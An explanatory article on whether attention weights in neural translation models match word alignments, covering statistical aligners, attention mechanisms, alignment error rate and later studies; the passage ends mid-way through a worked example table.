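# Whether attention weights in neural translation models correspond to word alignments

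## What word alignments and attention weights are, and how they are compared

Word alignment is the task of identifying which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. It developed within statistical machine translation, the dominant approach from the early 1990s to the mid-2010s, which learned from large collections of translated sentences how words and phrases map from one language to another. Neural machine translation replaced that approach with a single network that translates without a separate alignment step. In 2014, researchers added a component called attention to these networks. For each word of the translation, attention assigns every position in the source sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights for that word sum to 1. Plotted on a grid, these weights look much like a word alignment. Researchers soon began to interpret them as alignments, and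 they have disagreed since about whether that interpretation is justified.

The argument is partly about the models and partly about measurement, because attention weights are fractions and word alignments are links, and comparing them requires converting one into the other.

### Word alignment

The German sentence *Ich habe ja morgen einen Zahnarzttermin* translates into English as *I have a dentist's appointment tomorrow*. *Ich* aligns one to one with *I*, *habe* with *have*, *einen* with *a*, and *morgen* with *tomorrow*, although *morgen* is in the middle of the German sentence and *tomorrow* is at the end of the English one. The compound *Zahnarzttermin* aligns with both *dentist's* and *appointment*, which is a many-to-one alignment from English to German. The particle *ja*, which adds a sense of "as you know", has no English counterpart and stays unaligned.

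Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, define an alignment as any subset of the possible pairs of word positions. If $i$ numbers the words of the translation (the target sentence) and $j$ the words of the source sentence, an alignment is a set

$$A \subseteq \{(i,j) : i = 1,\dots,I;\; j = 1,\dots,J\}.$$

With German as the source, the example alignment is {(1,1), (2,2), (3,5), (4,6), (5,6), (6,4)}. A word may have one link, several or none. Och and Ney call correspondence between words subjective and single out idioms, free translations and missing function words as the hard cases. In the example, a second annotator might well link *ja* to *have*. This uncertainty affects every score that compares a machine's links with human ones.

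### How statistical aligners find links

An aligner normally works from sentence pairs alone, without any hand-made links. The IBM models, a series of increasingly complex probability models that Peter Brown and colleagues set out in full in 1993, treat the links as hidden variables. They suppose that each source word $f_j$ arose from exactly one word of the target sentence, the one at position $a_j$. (The direction looks backwards. Statistical systems searched for the target sentence that best accounted for the source.) Model 1, the simplest, gives a source sentence $f$ of $J$ words and an alignment $a$ the probability

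$$\Pr(f, a \mid e) = \frac{p(J \mid I)}{(I+1)^J} \prod_{j=1}^{J} p(f_j \mid e_{a_j}),$$

where $e$ is the target sentence of $I$ words, $p(J \mid I)$ is the probability of the source length, and $p(f_j \mid e_{a_j})$ is the probability that the target word has $f_j$ as its translation. The term $(I+1)^J$ counts the possible alignments. Each source word may link to any of the $I$ target words or to an extra "empty" word, which takes care of cases like *ja*. The dentist sentence has $7^6$ = 117,649 alignments, and Model 1 treats them all as equally likely until the word translations enter.

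Since nobody supplies the links, the translation probabilities have to come out of the text itself, through the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. Under the current probabilities, the chance that source word $f_j$ links to target position $i$ is

$$\frac{p(f_j \mid e_i)}{\sum_{i'} p(f_j \mid e_{i'})}.$$

The algorithm adds up these fractions over the whole collection as if they were counts of observed links, re-estimates the translation probabilities from the counts, and repeats. So Model 1 also produces, for each word, a set of fractions over the other sentence that sum to 1, but it computes them with both complete sentences as input.

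*Word Alignment* (2019), a chapter of University of Notre Dame course notes, gives a toy Spanish–English example in which one round of EM is enough to pair *associates* with *asociados*, while *and* could still match *garcia*, *y* or *asociados*. In the next round, *asociados* becomes a less likely match for *and*. The model never distinguishes *garcia* from *y*, either because it has no information about word order or because the two words always appear together in the toy text.

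Later models add that kind of information. Model 2 assigns a probability to each pairing of positions. The hidden Markov model (HMM) aligner makes each link depend on how far it jumps from the previous one, so neighbouring words tend to link to neighbouring words. Models 3 to 5 add fertility, the number of words that a word tends to produce in the other language. Och and Ney give the example of German *übermorgen*, which corresponds to the four English words *the day after tomorrow*.

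GIZA++, the program that became the standard aligner, implements the IBM models and the HMM. Och and Ney refined it from software that came out of a 1999 summer workshop, according to the survey page *IBM Models*. It trains the models in sequence, using the final parameters of a simpler model to initialize the next. Fraser and Marcu (2007), in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, ran Model 1, the HMM and Model 4 in that order. Och and Ney also combined Model 4 with the HMM into a Model 6, which Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, describes as the program's default. Comparisons that use GIZA++ can therefore involve somewhat different models.

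The fast-align program, which Chris Dyer, Victor Chahuneau and Noah Smith published in 2013, drops some of that complexity to run faster. It keeps the simple structure of Model 2 but replaces the large table of position probabilities with a short formula that favours links near the diagonal of the grid, where words have similar relative positions in their sentences.

All of these models link each source word to at most one target word. With German as the source, *Zahnarzttermin* can link to *dentist's* or *appointment* but not both, and Och and Ney use this compound to illustrate the links that such models systematically miss. To recover those links, they train the aligner once in each direction and merge the results. With English as the source, *dentist's* and *appointment* can both link to *Zahnarzttermin*.

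If the forward run linked the compound only to *appointment*, the intersection of the two runs, meaning the links they share, contains *appointment*–*Zahnarzttermin* but misses *dentist's*. The union recovers the missing link but also includes any wrong links from either run. Och and Ney's refined method starts from the intersection and adds a link from either run if neither word has a link yet, or if the new link is next to an existing one on the grid, with a condition that prevents solid blocks of links. In the dentist sentence, it recovers the link to *dentist's* because that link is next to the existing one. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used a method of the same family, grow-diag-final-and, to merge the GIZA++ alignments that they compared with attention.

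### How a recurrent model computes attention weights

Most neural translation systems in 2014 consisted of two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and update a state vector at each step. An encoder compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder generated the translation from that vector word by word. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck, because these systems' translation quality fell quickly as sentences grew longer. They instead kept one vector for each source position and let the decoder use a different mixture of these vectors at each step.

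In their model, one recurrent network runs over the source sentence from left to right and another from right to left. The model joins their states at each position $j$ into a single encoder state, $h_j$. This state therefore carries information about the whole sentence, but mostly about the words near $j$, because recurrent networks retain recent inputs best. A weight on position $j$ is thus a weight on this vector, and only loosely a weight on the word at $j$.

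Before the decoder generates target word $i$, a small scoring network compares the decoder state $s_{i-1}$, which summarises the translation so far, with each encoder state:

$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j).$$

The vector $v$ and the matrices $W$ and $U$ are parameters that the model learns. A softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{J} \exp(e_{ik})}.$$

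For a source sentence of three words, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so every source position always receives some weight, however small. The weighted sum of the encoder states is the context vector,

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_{ij} h_j,$$

and the decoder uses it twice, to update its own state and to predict the next word:

$$s_i = f(s_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, c_i), \qquad p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x) = g(y_{i-1}, s_i, c_i).$$

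Here $x$ is the source sentence, $y_{i-1}$ is the previous target word, and $f$ and $g$ are further parts of the network.

Training uses no correct alignments. It adjusts all the parameters together, including those of the scoring network, to raise the probability of the reference translations. The IBM models need EM because their links are hidden variables, but attention weights are ordinary intermediate values, so gradients pass directly through them. Bahdanau and colleagues nevertheless called the scoring network an "alignment model" and plotted the attention weights in the first heatmaps.

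Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, rearranged the steps. Their decoder first updates its state, $s_i$, with the previous word $y_{i-1}$ as input, and only then computes the scores from that current state. They tried several scoring functions, among them the plain dot product $s_i^\top h_j$ and a version with a learned matrix in between, $s_i^\top W h_j$. The softmax and the context vector stay as before. A further layer combines the context vector with the decoder state, and the model predicts the word from the result:

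$$\tilde{s}_i = \tanh(W_c [c_i ; s_i]), \qquad p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_s \tilde{s}_i).$$

Side by side, the two orders of computation are:

- Bahdanau and colleagues: $s_{i-1} \rightarrow \alpha_i \rightarrow c_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow y_i$
- Luong and colleagues: $s_i \rightarrow \alpha_i \rightarrow c_i \rightarrow \tilde{s}_i \rightarrow y_i$

The previous target word $y_{i-1}$ is a direct input to Luong's scores but not to Bahdanau's, which use the state $s_{i-1}$ that the model computes before it has that word. In both versions, the model computes the weights before it has the word $y_i$ they are supposed to align, which matters when training attention to match alignments. The encoders also differ. Luong and colleagues used a stacked encoder that reads the reversed source sentence in one direction, so each encoder state covers the words on only one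 side of its position.

Luong's order has a side effect. The context vector influences the next word but does not feed into the decoder state, so the model chooses its weights at each step without a direct record of where the earlier weights fell. Statistical systems often kept such a record, a list of the source words they had already translated. Luong and colleagues therefore introduced input feeding, in which the decoder receives the combined vector from the previous step together with the previous word:

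$$s_i = f(s_{i-1}, [\tilde{s}_{i-1} ; y_{i-1}]).$$

Bahdanau's model gets a similar effect without the extra connection, since $c_i$ already enters $s_i$. Ghader and Monz trained one model with input feeding and one without, which they call "non-recurrent", to compare their attention.

Global attention also takes time to compute, because it scores every source position for every target word. A thirty-word sentence with a thirty-word translation needs 900 scores. Luong and colleagues proposed local attention to reduce this computation. The model picks a centre position in the source sentence and spreads its weights only over a window of ten words on either side. In the monotonic variant, the centre for target word $i$ is source position $i$. In the predictive variant, a small network estimates the centre from the decoder state, and a bell curve around that point shrinks the weights of distant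 words. Both variants build in the assumption about alignment that a target word depends on one neighbourhood of the source.

Later models, in particular the Transformer, also apply attention within a single sentence. In these models, attention from the decoder to the source sentence is called cross-attention.

### From weights to links

Human annotators align the words of particular sentence pairs. A translation model may translate the same source sentence with different words in a different order, and there would then be no human links to compare with its weights. Researchers avoid this problem with forced decoding. They run the model on the source sentence and, at each step, give the decoder the next word of the annotated translation, regardless of the model's own prediction. The model still computes its weights, which gives one row of weights for each word of that translation. However,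 some rows come from steps at which the model would have chosen a different word.

To turn the rows into links, Luong and colleagues took the source word with the highest weight for each target word and discarded the rest, and Ghader and Monz followed them. Suppose a model produces these weights for a three-word translation of a three-word sentence:

| Target word | Source word 1 | Source word 2 | Source word 3 | Link |
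|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | (1,1) |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | (2,2) |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | (3,2) |

The extracted alignment is {(1,1), (2,2), (3,2)}. Luong and colleagues describe such alignments as one-to-one, but the rule allows one source word per target word, so two target words can share a source word, as target words 2 and 3 do here.

A less obvious decision is which target word each row of weights belongs to. At step $i$, Luong's decoder takes in $y_{i-1}$ and predicts $y_i$, and the weights could be assigned to either word. In a footnote, Luong and colleagues assign them to the input word $y_{i-1}$ when the scores compare decoder and encoder states, and to the predicted word $y_i$ when the scores depend on the decoder state alone. Moving every row by one word changes nearly every link, so two studies that assign rows differently can report quite different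 agreement for the same model.

### Scoring the links

Och and Ney had their annotators mark unambiguous links as sure and doubtful ones as possible, especially in idioms, free translations and function words without a clear counterpart. Two people typically annotate each sentence and revise their work after seeing where they differ. The set $S$ contains the sure links on which both agree, and the set $P$ contains every link that either of them marked, so $S$ is a subset of $P$.

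How much the distinction between sure and possible links matters depends on the data. The French–English set that Fraser and Marcu used, from Canadian parliamentary debates, has 4,376 sure links and 19,222 possible ones in 484 sentences. Luong and colleagues tested attention on the German–English set from RWTH Aachen University, as did Ghader and Monz. It has 10,534 links in 508 sentences from the European Parliament, and 91% of the links are sure.

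Given a machine's links $A$, precision is the share of them that the annotators allow, and recall is the share of the sure links that the machine found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap P|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|S|}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Alignment error rate (AER) puts the same counts into one fraction:

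$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}.$$

Lower AER is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose the annotators marked (1,1) and (2,3) as sure and (3,2) as possible. Of the model's three links in the table, (1,1) is sure, and both (1,1) and (3,2) are at least possible. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2, F1 is 0.57, and AER is 1 − (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.40. AER equals 1 − F1 when every human link is sure, but here the possible link makes the two differ slightly, 0.40 against 0.43.

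In Och and Ney's tests on 34,000 German–English sentence pairs from spoken dialogues about appointments and travel, a simple measure of how often two words occur together reached an AER of 29.0%, Model 1 reached 17.0%, the HMM 9.2% and Model 4 as low as 6.5%. With only 500 sentence pairs, the same Model 4 set-up scored 17.3%. Researchers also train aligners on the sentences they test them on, which Och and Ney consider legitimate because the training uses no human links. Luong and colleagues likewise added their 508 test pairs to a million others before running the Berkeley aligner, another statistical tool, for comparison.

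Taking one link per target word cannot leave a word unaligned, so every target word without a human link lowers precision. It also cannot give a target word two links, so recall cannot reach 1 if the annotators did. Translating the dentist sentence from English into German shows both effects. The six German words have six sure links among them, two of which belong to *Zahnarzttermin* and none to *ja*. A model whose highest weight always fell on a correct source word, where one exists, would find five of the six links and add a wrong one for *ja*. Its AER would be 1 − (5 + 5)/(6 + 6) = 0.17. From German into English, each target word has exactly one link, and equally accurate attention would have an AER of 0. GIZA++ can leave words unaligned because it has an empty word, and can give a word several links because it merges both directions, so part of any gap between attention and an aligner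 comes from the extraction rule.

AER has its own weakness, which is that it does not penalize an imbalance between precision and recall. Fraser and Marcu compare two alignments of 100 links each, against 100 sure links. In the first, 50 links are sure and the rest are wrong, so precision and recall are both 0.50. In the second, 75 links are possible, of which 25 are sure, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.25. F1 falls from 0.50 to 0.375, as it should when precision and recall are so unequal, but AER is 0.5 in both cases. An aligner can therefore lower its AER by proposing only the few links it is most certain of. In the three-word example, deleting the wrong link (2,2) lowers AER from 0.40 to 0.25, although the model has found no new correct links. Attention under the one-link rule cannot lower its AER this way, because it must propose a link for every target word.

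Fraser and Marcu also tested whether AER predicts the translation quality of a phrase-based statistical system built on the alignments. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with human reference translations. For French–English the relation was weak, with an r² of 0.16, where 1 would mean that one score determines the other. It rose to 0.67 when they used F1 on a smaller set that they had re-annotated with sure links only. They concluded that researchers should stop using AER. Researchers on attention used it anyway, but on the RWTH data the problem is probably small, because 91% of the links are sure and AER therefore stays close to 1 − F1. The weak correlation does not apply directly to neural models, which do not build their translations from extracted links.

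A different loss comes from discarding all but the highest weight. In the table, target word 2 gave a weight of 0.40 to the correct source word, and AER would have been the same had that weight been 0.05. Ghader and Monz therefore added a measure that uses the whole row. They convert the human links into weights, so that a target word with two links has ½ on each source word and a target word without links has equal weight on all of them, and then compute the cross-entropy between these weights and the model's:

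$$L(y_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathrm{Al}_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij},$$

where $\mathrm{Al}_{ij}$ is the weight derived from the human links. They call the result attention loss. For target word 2 it is 0.92 (with natural logarithms) when the correct source word has a weight of 0.40, and 3.00 when the weight is 0.05. It has its own quirk: for a word with two human links, even a perfect match leaves a loss of 0.69.

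## The view that attention is a learned soft alignment

Bahdanau and colleagues call their scoring network an alignment model, and they mean it fairly literally. They treat the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that target word $y_i$ is aligned to, or translated from, source word $x_j$. On this reading, the context vector is the expected encoder state, which is the average of the encoder states weighted by these probabilities.

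The view is appealing largely because the model is never told which source words matter for a given target word. If its weights fall on the right ones, it has learned word alignment on its own. Luong and colleagues describe word alignments as a by-product of attentional models, and Li (2022) still presents attention as inspired by the idea of alignment.

### The English–French heatmaps

Bahdanau and colleagues published four heatmaps, each showing an English sentence against the model's French translation. They call one of the sentences arbitrary and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words. In all four, most of the strong weights lie along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order.

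The more impressive cases are off the diagonal. The model translated *European Economic Area* as *zone économique européenne*, which reverses the order of the three words. When it generated *zone*, it skipped *European* and *Economic* and put its weight on *Area*. For the next two French words, the weight moved back through the English phrase one word at a time. A human annotator would draw the same links. Bahdanau and colleagues contrast this with Alex Graves's 2013 handwriting generator, which used a similar mechanism but could only move its weights forward. They consider that restriction a severe problem for translation, which often has to reorder words over long distances.

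Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio argue for soft links over hard ones using the phrase *the man*, which their model translated as *l'homme*. A hard alignment links *the* to *l'* and *man* to *homme*. They point out that this does not help a translator, because the French article can be *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*, depending on the noun that follows. In the heatmap, the model gave weight to both *the* and *man* when it generated *l'*, and it chose the right form. They add that soft weights handle source and target phrases of different lengths without the empty word that statistical aligners need.

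The article example supports soft weights as a translation method, but it fits poorly with the claim that the weights are an alignment. An annotator would align *l'* with *the*. The weight on *man* instead reflects information that the model used to choose the form of the article. The model may not have needed this weight, because the backward half of the encoder reads *man* before it reaches *the*, so the encoder state at *the* already contains some information about the noun.

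Four heatmaps are also a small sample, and the sentences were easy because they were short and had no unknown words. English and French have similar word order, so weights that moved along the diagonal would look right most of the time. Bahdanau and colleagues judged the alignments by eye and reported that they matched intuition.

Their other evidence was translation quality. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75 on the full English–French test set. The model without attention became much worse as sentences grew longer, while the best attention model showed no decline even at 50 words or more. These results are good evidence that a single fixed-length vector is a bottleneck, which was their reason for building the model, but much weaker evidence of alignment. A decoder that can draw on thirty encoder states has more information available than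 one with a single vector, and the weights that make the best use of those states may not match the links an annotator would draw.

### The first test on a whole data set

Luong and colleagues noted that nobody had assessed the learned alignments as a whole. They did this using forced decoding from English into German on the 508 RWTH sentence pairs, keeping one link per target word. The table gives the alignments' AER scores and the BLEU scores of the same kinds of model on English–German news text.

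| System | AER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Global attention (location scoring) | 0.39 | 19.3 |
| Local attention, monotonic (local-m) | 0.34 | 20.4 |
| Local attention, predictive (local-p) | 0.36 | 20.9 |
| Ensemble of attention models | 0.34 | 23.0 |
| Berkeley aligner | 0.32 | – |

"Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation" describes its attention models' alignment error rates as comparable to the Berkeley aligner's, which is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view. The Berkeley aligner is a dedicated tool that could give a word several links. The attention models were trained without any links and could propose only one per target word, yet their best error rate was only 0.02 higher. However, the translation models had trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs and the aligner on about a million, and aligners improve with more data.

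A larger reservation concerns the row for global attention. This model computes its weights from the decoder state alone, without comparing it with the encoder states:

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W_a s_i).$$

Each row of the matrix $W_a$ belongs to a source position, so the model can give the seventh position a high weight regardless of which word is there. For short sentences, it uses only as many positions as there are source words. The decoder state does carry some information about the source sentence, partly through input feeding, but it is still surprising that such a model gets within 0.05 of the best attention score. Part of the agreement may come from the decoder state tracking roughly how far the translation has progressed.

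Luong and colleagues did not report an alignment error rate for global attention with dot-product scoring, although it translated better than the version with location-based scoring (20.5 BLEU against 19.3). They concluded that local attention aligns better than global attention, but the models they compared differ in both the window and the scoring function, so the results do not show which of the two made the difference.

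They also remarked that AER and translation quality are not well correlated, citing Fraser and Marcu. Their ensemble translated far better than local-m but had the same AER, and local-p translated slightly better than local-m with a slightly worse AER. Four systems are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out, and the BLEU and AER scores come from different texts. But if the remark is right, it weakens the case Bahdanau and colleagues had made a year earlier, because better translations would not be evidence of better alignments.

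In the same paper, Luong and colleagues found their heatmaps less sharp than the English–French ones, and suggested that English–German might be harder. Their global model also showed bright stripes at *reality* and at the full stop, near the end of the English sentence. Because the encoder read the sentence in reverse, these were among the first items it received, and Luong and colleagues concluded that the model tends to refer back to the beginning of its input. This tendency has nothing to do with which words translate each other.

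### Replacing unknown words

Other researchers put the alignment reading to practical use, which also tests it. Early neural systems could generate only words from a fixed list, usually the 30,000 to 80,000 most frequent, because the decoder had to score every word on the list at each step. Any other word came out as an unknown-word symbol. If attention weights are alignments, the system can replace this symbol with a translation of the source word that has the highest weight at that step, or with the source word itself.

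In *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation*, Jean, Cho and colleagues (2014) used attention weights in the model of Bahdanau and colleagues to replace unknown words in its translations. For each unknown word, they took the most-attended source word. If it began with a lowercase letter, they looked it up in a bilingual dictionary built with fast-align. Otherwise they copied it unchanged, which suits names. BLEU rose from 29.97 to 33.08 for English–French and from 16.46 to 18.97 for English–German. With a vocabulary of 500,000 words, fewer words were unknown, and the gains fell to about 0.8 and 1.4 points.

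Luong and colleagues gained 1.9 BLEU from the same technique for English–German and 2.1 for German–English, and concluded that their models "do learn useful alignments" for unknown words. Attention with location scoring gained only 1.2, against 1.8 or 1.9 for the models that compared decoder and encoder states, and they took this as a sign that location scoring does not learn good alignments.

The gains show that the highest weight often falls on the right source word, but not how often. An unknown-word symbol matches nothing in the reference translation, so replacing it with a wrong word does not lower BLEU, while the right word raises it. A method that was wrong half the time would still raise the score. Jean and colleagues report that a 30,000-word French vocabulary covers 94.6% of the words in their test set, so the technique affects only about one word in twenty. These are largely names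 and other rare words, which usually have one clear counterpart. Particles like *ja* are frequent enough to be in any vocabulary, so the technique never tests them.

A model without attention can achieve similar gains. In *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014) ran the Berkeley aligner over their English–French training data and replaced each unknown French word with a symbol that encoded the distance to its English source word, up to seven positions in either direction. A plain encoder–decoder learned to generate these symbols, and a dictionary filled in the words. With a 40,000-word vocabulary, BLEU rose by 2.3 for a single model and 2.8 for an ensemble. So the approximate position of the source word is enough to replace an unknown word, and a network can learn to predict that position without attention weights. The comparison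 partly favours attention, though, because attention doesn't need an aligner's output to learn these positions, as this model did.

### Tracking which words the model has translated

A phrase-based statistical system records which source words it has translated. For a four-word sentence, the record starts as {0, 0, 0, 0}, becomes {0, 1, 1, 0} after the system translates the second and third words, and must be all 1s before the system can finish. Without such a record, standard neural models tended to translate some words twice and omit others. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) gives a Chinese example in which the model translated *guānbì* ("close") twice and left out *bèipò* ("be forced to").

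Their solution relies directly on the alignment reading. If a weight is the degree to which a target word translates a source word, then the sum of a source word's weights so far measures how much of it the model has translated. They call this sum its coverage:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{\Phi_j}\sum_{k=1}^{i} \alpha_{kj}.$$

The divisor $\Phi_j$ is the word's fertility, which a small network predicts from the encoder state, up to a maximum of two target words. The coverage then enters the scoring function as an additional input:

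$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j + V C_{i-1,j}).$$

If every fertility is 1 in the three-word example from the previous section, the source words have coverage of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50 after the first two target words, so the third source word has the most left to translate. After all three target words, coverage is 1.05, 1.30 and 0.65. The formula doesn't require the model to avoid words with high coverage. The matrix $V$ is learned, so the model can use coverage in whatever way improves its translations. Tu and colleagues found that the model did learn to give less weight to words with higher coverage.

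They also tried replacing the running sum with a small recurrent network that updates up to ten numbers for each source word. Trained on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs, the model of Bahdanau and colleagues averaged 28.32 BLEU on three test sets. The plain sum raised this to 29.42, predicted fertility to 29.86 and the ten-number network to 30.14. Two people judged 200 sentences without knowing which system had produced each translation. They found that the original model left 25.0% of the source words untranslated and translated 4.5% too many times. The ten-number network reduced these figures to 16.7% and 2.7%.

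Tu and colleagues then measured alignment on 900 hand-aligned sentence pairs. On a scale from 0 to 100, AER fell from 54.67 to 50.50 with the ten-number network. A soft version of AER, which uses the weights directly instead of first reducing them to links, fell from 67.00 to 64.25. The improvement supports the alignment reading, but an AER above 50 does not. It is much worse than the 34 to 39 that Luong and colleagues found, although the languages, annotation and models all differ. Translation and alignment did not always improve together. The simplest version of the recurrent network gained 0.8 BLEU while AER barely moved, from 54.67 to 54.46.

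Mi, Sankaran and colleagues (2016), in *Coverage Embedding Models for Neural Machine Translation*, found a wider gap between the two. Their model gives each source word a vector of 100 numbers that starts "full". As the model translates, it reduces the vector according to the attention weight and the word it has just generated, so that the vector of a fully translated word should end near zero. On one test set, the number of repeated phrases of four words or more fell from 209 to 50. The alignments hardly changed, with F1 rising from 44.21 to 46.47 on 447 hand-aligned sentences. They also report an F1 of 75.96 for an aligner trained on a large hand-aligned collection. The translation models had no such training data, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of about 30 points.

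Coverage was useful enough that *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), which describes a production system, included a coverage penalty in its search for the best translation. The success of coverage shows that past attention weights carry information about what the model has already translated. Because the model learns how to use that information, coverage could work even if the weights were only fairly loosely related to the translated words.

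### Adding the assumptions of alignment models

Cohn, Hoang and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Structural Alignment Biases into an Attentional Neural Translation Model*, took the correspondence between attention and alignment as their starting point and asked what attention lacked by comparison with the IBM and HMM aligners. They added four of the aligners' assumptions:

- **Position.** The scoring function receives the logarithms of the target position, the source position and the source length, so it can learn to favour the diagonal, as Model 2 and fast-align do.
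- **Dependence on the previous link.** When it scores a source position, the function also receives the weights that the previous target word gave to that position and its neighbours. If the last word put most of its weight on position 4, the model can learn to prefer position 5, as the HMM aligner does.
- **Fertility.** The function receives the sum of all earlier weights around each position, much like the coverage of Tu and colleagues. A second version, which they call global fertility, adds a term to the training objective that scores the total weight each source word has received against a predicted range.
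- **Agreement between directions.** They train a model for each translation direction together and reward the pair when their weights match. This is a soft counterpart to merging two runs of an aligner.

They tested these additions on small training sets, with 44,016 sentence pairs for Chinese–English and 100,000 each for Russian, Estonian and Romanian paired with English. Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the reference translation better. For Chinese–English, plain attention had a perplexity of 4.77. Adding position, the previous link and the sums of earlier weights reduced it to 4.56, and training both directions together reduced it to 4.44. They also used the models to choose among candidate translations from a phrase-based system. Compared with plain attention, this significantly improved BLEU for Chinese and Estonian but left it about the same for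 Russian and Romanian.

Cohn and colleagues conclude that plain attention misses many well-known properties of word-based models. A defender of the alignment view could reply that the model had too little data to learn them, since an aligner's built-in assumptions help most when data is scarce. The experiments cannot settle this because Cohn and colleagues did not score the weights against human-annotated word links. The results show that assumptions about alignment help a model predict translations, but not that they make the weights better alignments.

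Global fertility is the most demanding of these additions, because it trains the weights to behave like counts of translated words. Perplexity rose from 4.56 to 5.20 when Cohn and colleagues included it from the start of training, but fell to 4.31 when they added it to an already trained model. In their sample heatmaps, global fertility also put more weight on the markers at the beginning and end of the sentence, which don't correspond to any word.

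Tu and colleagues tried a similar objective. It penalised the model whenever the total weight on a source word differed from its predicted fertility:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\Phi_j - \sum_{i=1}^{I}\alpha_{ij}\Big)^2.$$

If the weights were alignments, this should at least have done no harm. It slightly improved the alignments but consistently made the translations worse, so Tu and colleagues dropped it. They argued that because an encoder state covers more than its own word, a weight on it "cannot be interpreted as the proportion of the corresponding word being translated". Yet their own coverage formula adds up weights as if they were such proportions. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, concluded more broadly that attention arguably does not function as a word alignment, at least not in the way that alignment did in statistical systems.

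## How far attention agreed with statistical aligners in early tests

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles compared neural translation with phrase-based statistical translation on six problems, including unfamiliar subject matter, rare words, long sentences and word alignment. Luong and colleagues and Tu and colleagues had each scored attention in a single translation direction, but Koehn and Knowles tested six. Attention agreed fairly closely with a statistical aligner in five of them and very little in the other.

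### Why attention might not act as an alignment

Koehn and Knowles grant that attention and statistical alignment are both hidden quantities used to compute probabilities for words or phrases, but they think attention has a broader role. When a model translates a verb, it may also attend to the verb's subject and object, because these can settle which meaning the verb has. English *runs*, for example, becomes *leitet* in German when the object is a company and *fließt* when the subject is a river. An annotator would link the German verb only to *runs*. A model that put a third of its weight on *company* would not match the annotator's alignment, but it might well translate better as a result.

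Their other reason is that the encoder gives every state some information about the whole sentence. If the state at *runs* already carries information about *company*, the decoder has less need to attend to *company* separately, and the weights could stay close to an alignment. But the states on either side of *runs* also carry information about *runs*, so a model could put its weight one word away and perhaps lose little. Neither reason is enough to predict how large the disagreement should be.

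Whether attention matched word alignments mattered in practice because other researchers were already using the weights as alignments. Koehn and Knowles mention the coverage models of Tu and colleagues, and 2016 work by Philip Arthur and colleagues, who used attention to decide which source word's dictionary translations to mix into the model's predictions.

### How the test worked

Koehn and Knowles used models that the University of Edinburgh had released after the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual news translation competition. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) describes recurrent models with the attention of Bahdanau and colleagues, one for each direction between English and Czech, German, Romanian and Russian. The German–English training data consisted of 4.2 million human-translated sentence pairs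 and 4.2 million pairs made by machine-translating English news into German. Koehn and Knowles left Romanian out of their alignment test.

These models work on parts of words as well as whole words. Edinburgh used byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. It made 89,500 merges for each language pair. Frequent words end up as one symbol, while rare words stay in pieces. Koehn and Knowles give the example of the surname *Elabdellaoui*, which splits into *E*, *lab*, *d*, *ell*, *a* and *oui* and comes through the translation unchanged.

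Koehn and Knowles let each model translate freely and compared its attention weights with links between the input and the model's own output. This avoids forced decoding, which at some steps makes a model accept a word it would not have chosen. Nobody had aligned these translations by hand, so Koehn and Knowles produced the links with fast-align. They trained it on the same parallel data as the translation models, then applied it to each input sentence and its machine translation.

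They compared the two with a pair of scores:

- **Match score:** the share of output words for which the input word with the highest attention weight is the one that fast-align links.
- **Probability mass score:** the attention weight that falls on the input words that fast-align links, averaged over the output words.

For both scores, the weight of an input word split into subwords is the sum of the subwords' weights, and the row of weights for a split output word is the average of its subwords' rows. If fast-align links an output word to *n* input words, the match score counts the output word as correct when those *n* words have the *n* highest weights, and the mass score adds up their weights. Neither score includes output words without links.

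The end of the dentist sentence can serve as an example, this time from English into German. Suppose that *dentist's* splits into *dent* and *ist's*, that *Zahnarzttermin* splits into *Zahnarzt* and *termin*, and that the model produces these weights:

| Output piece | a | dent | ist's | appointment | tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ja | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| morgen | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
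| einen | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
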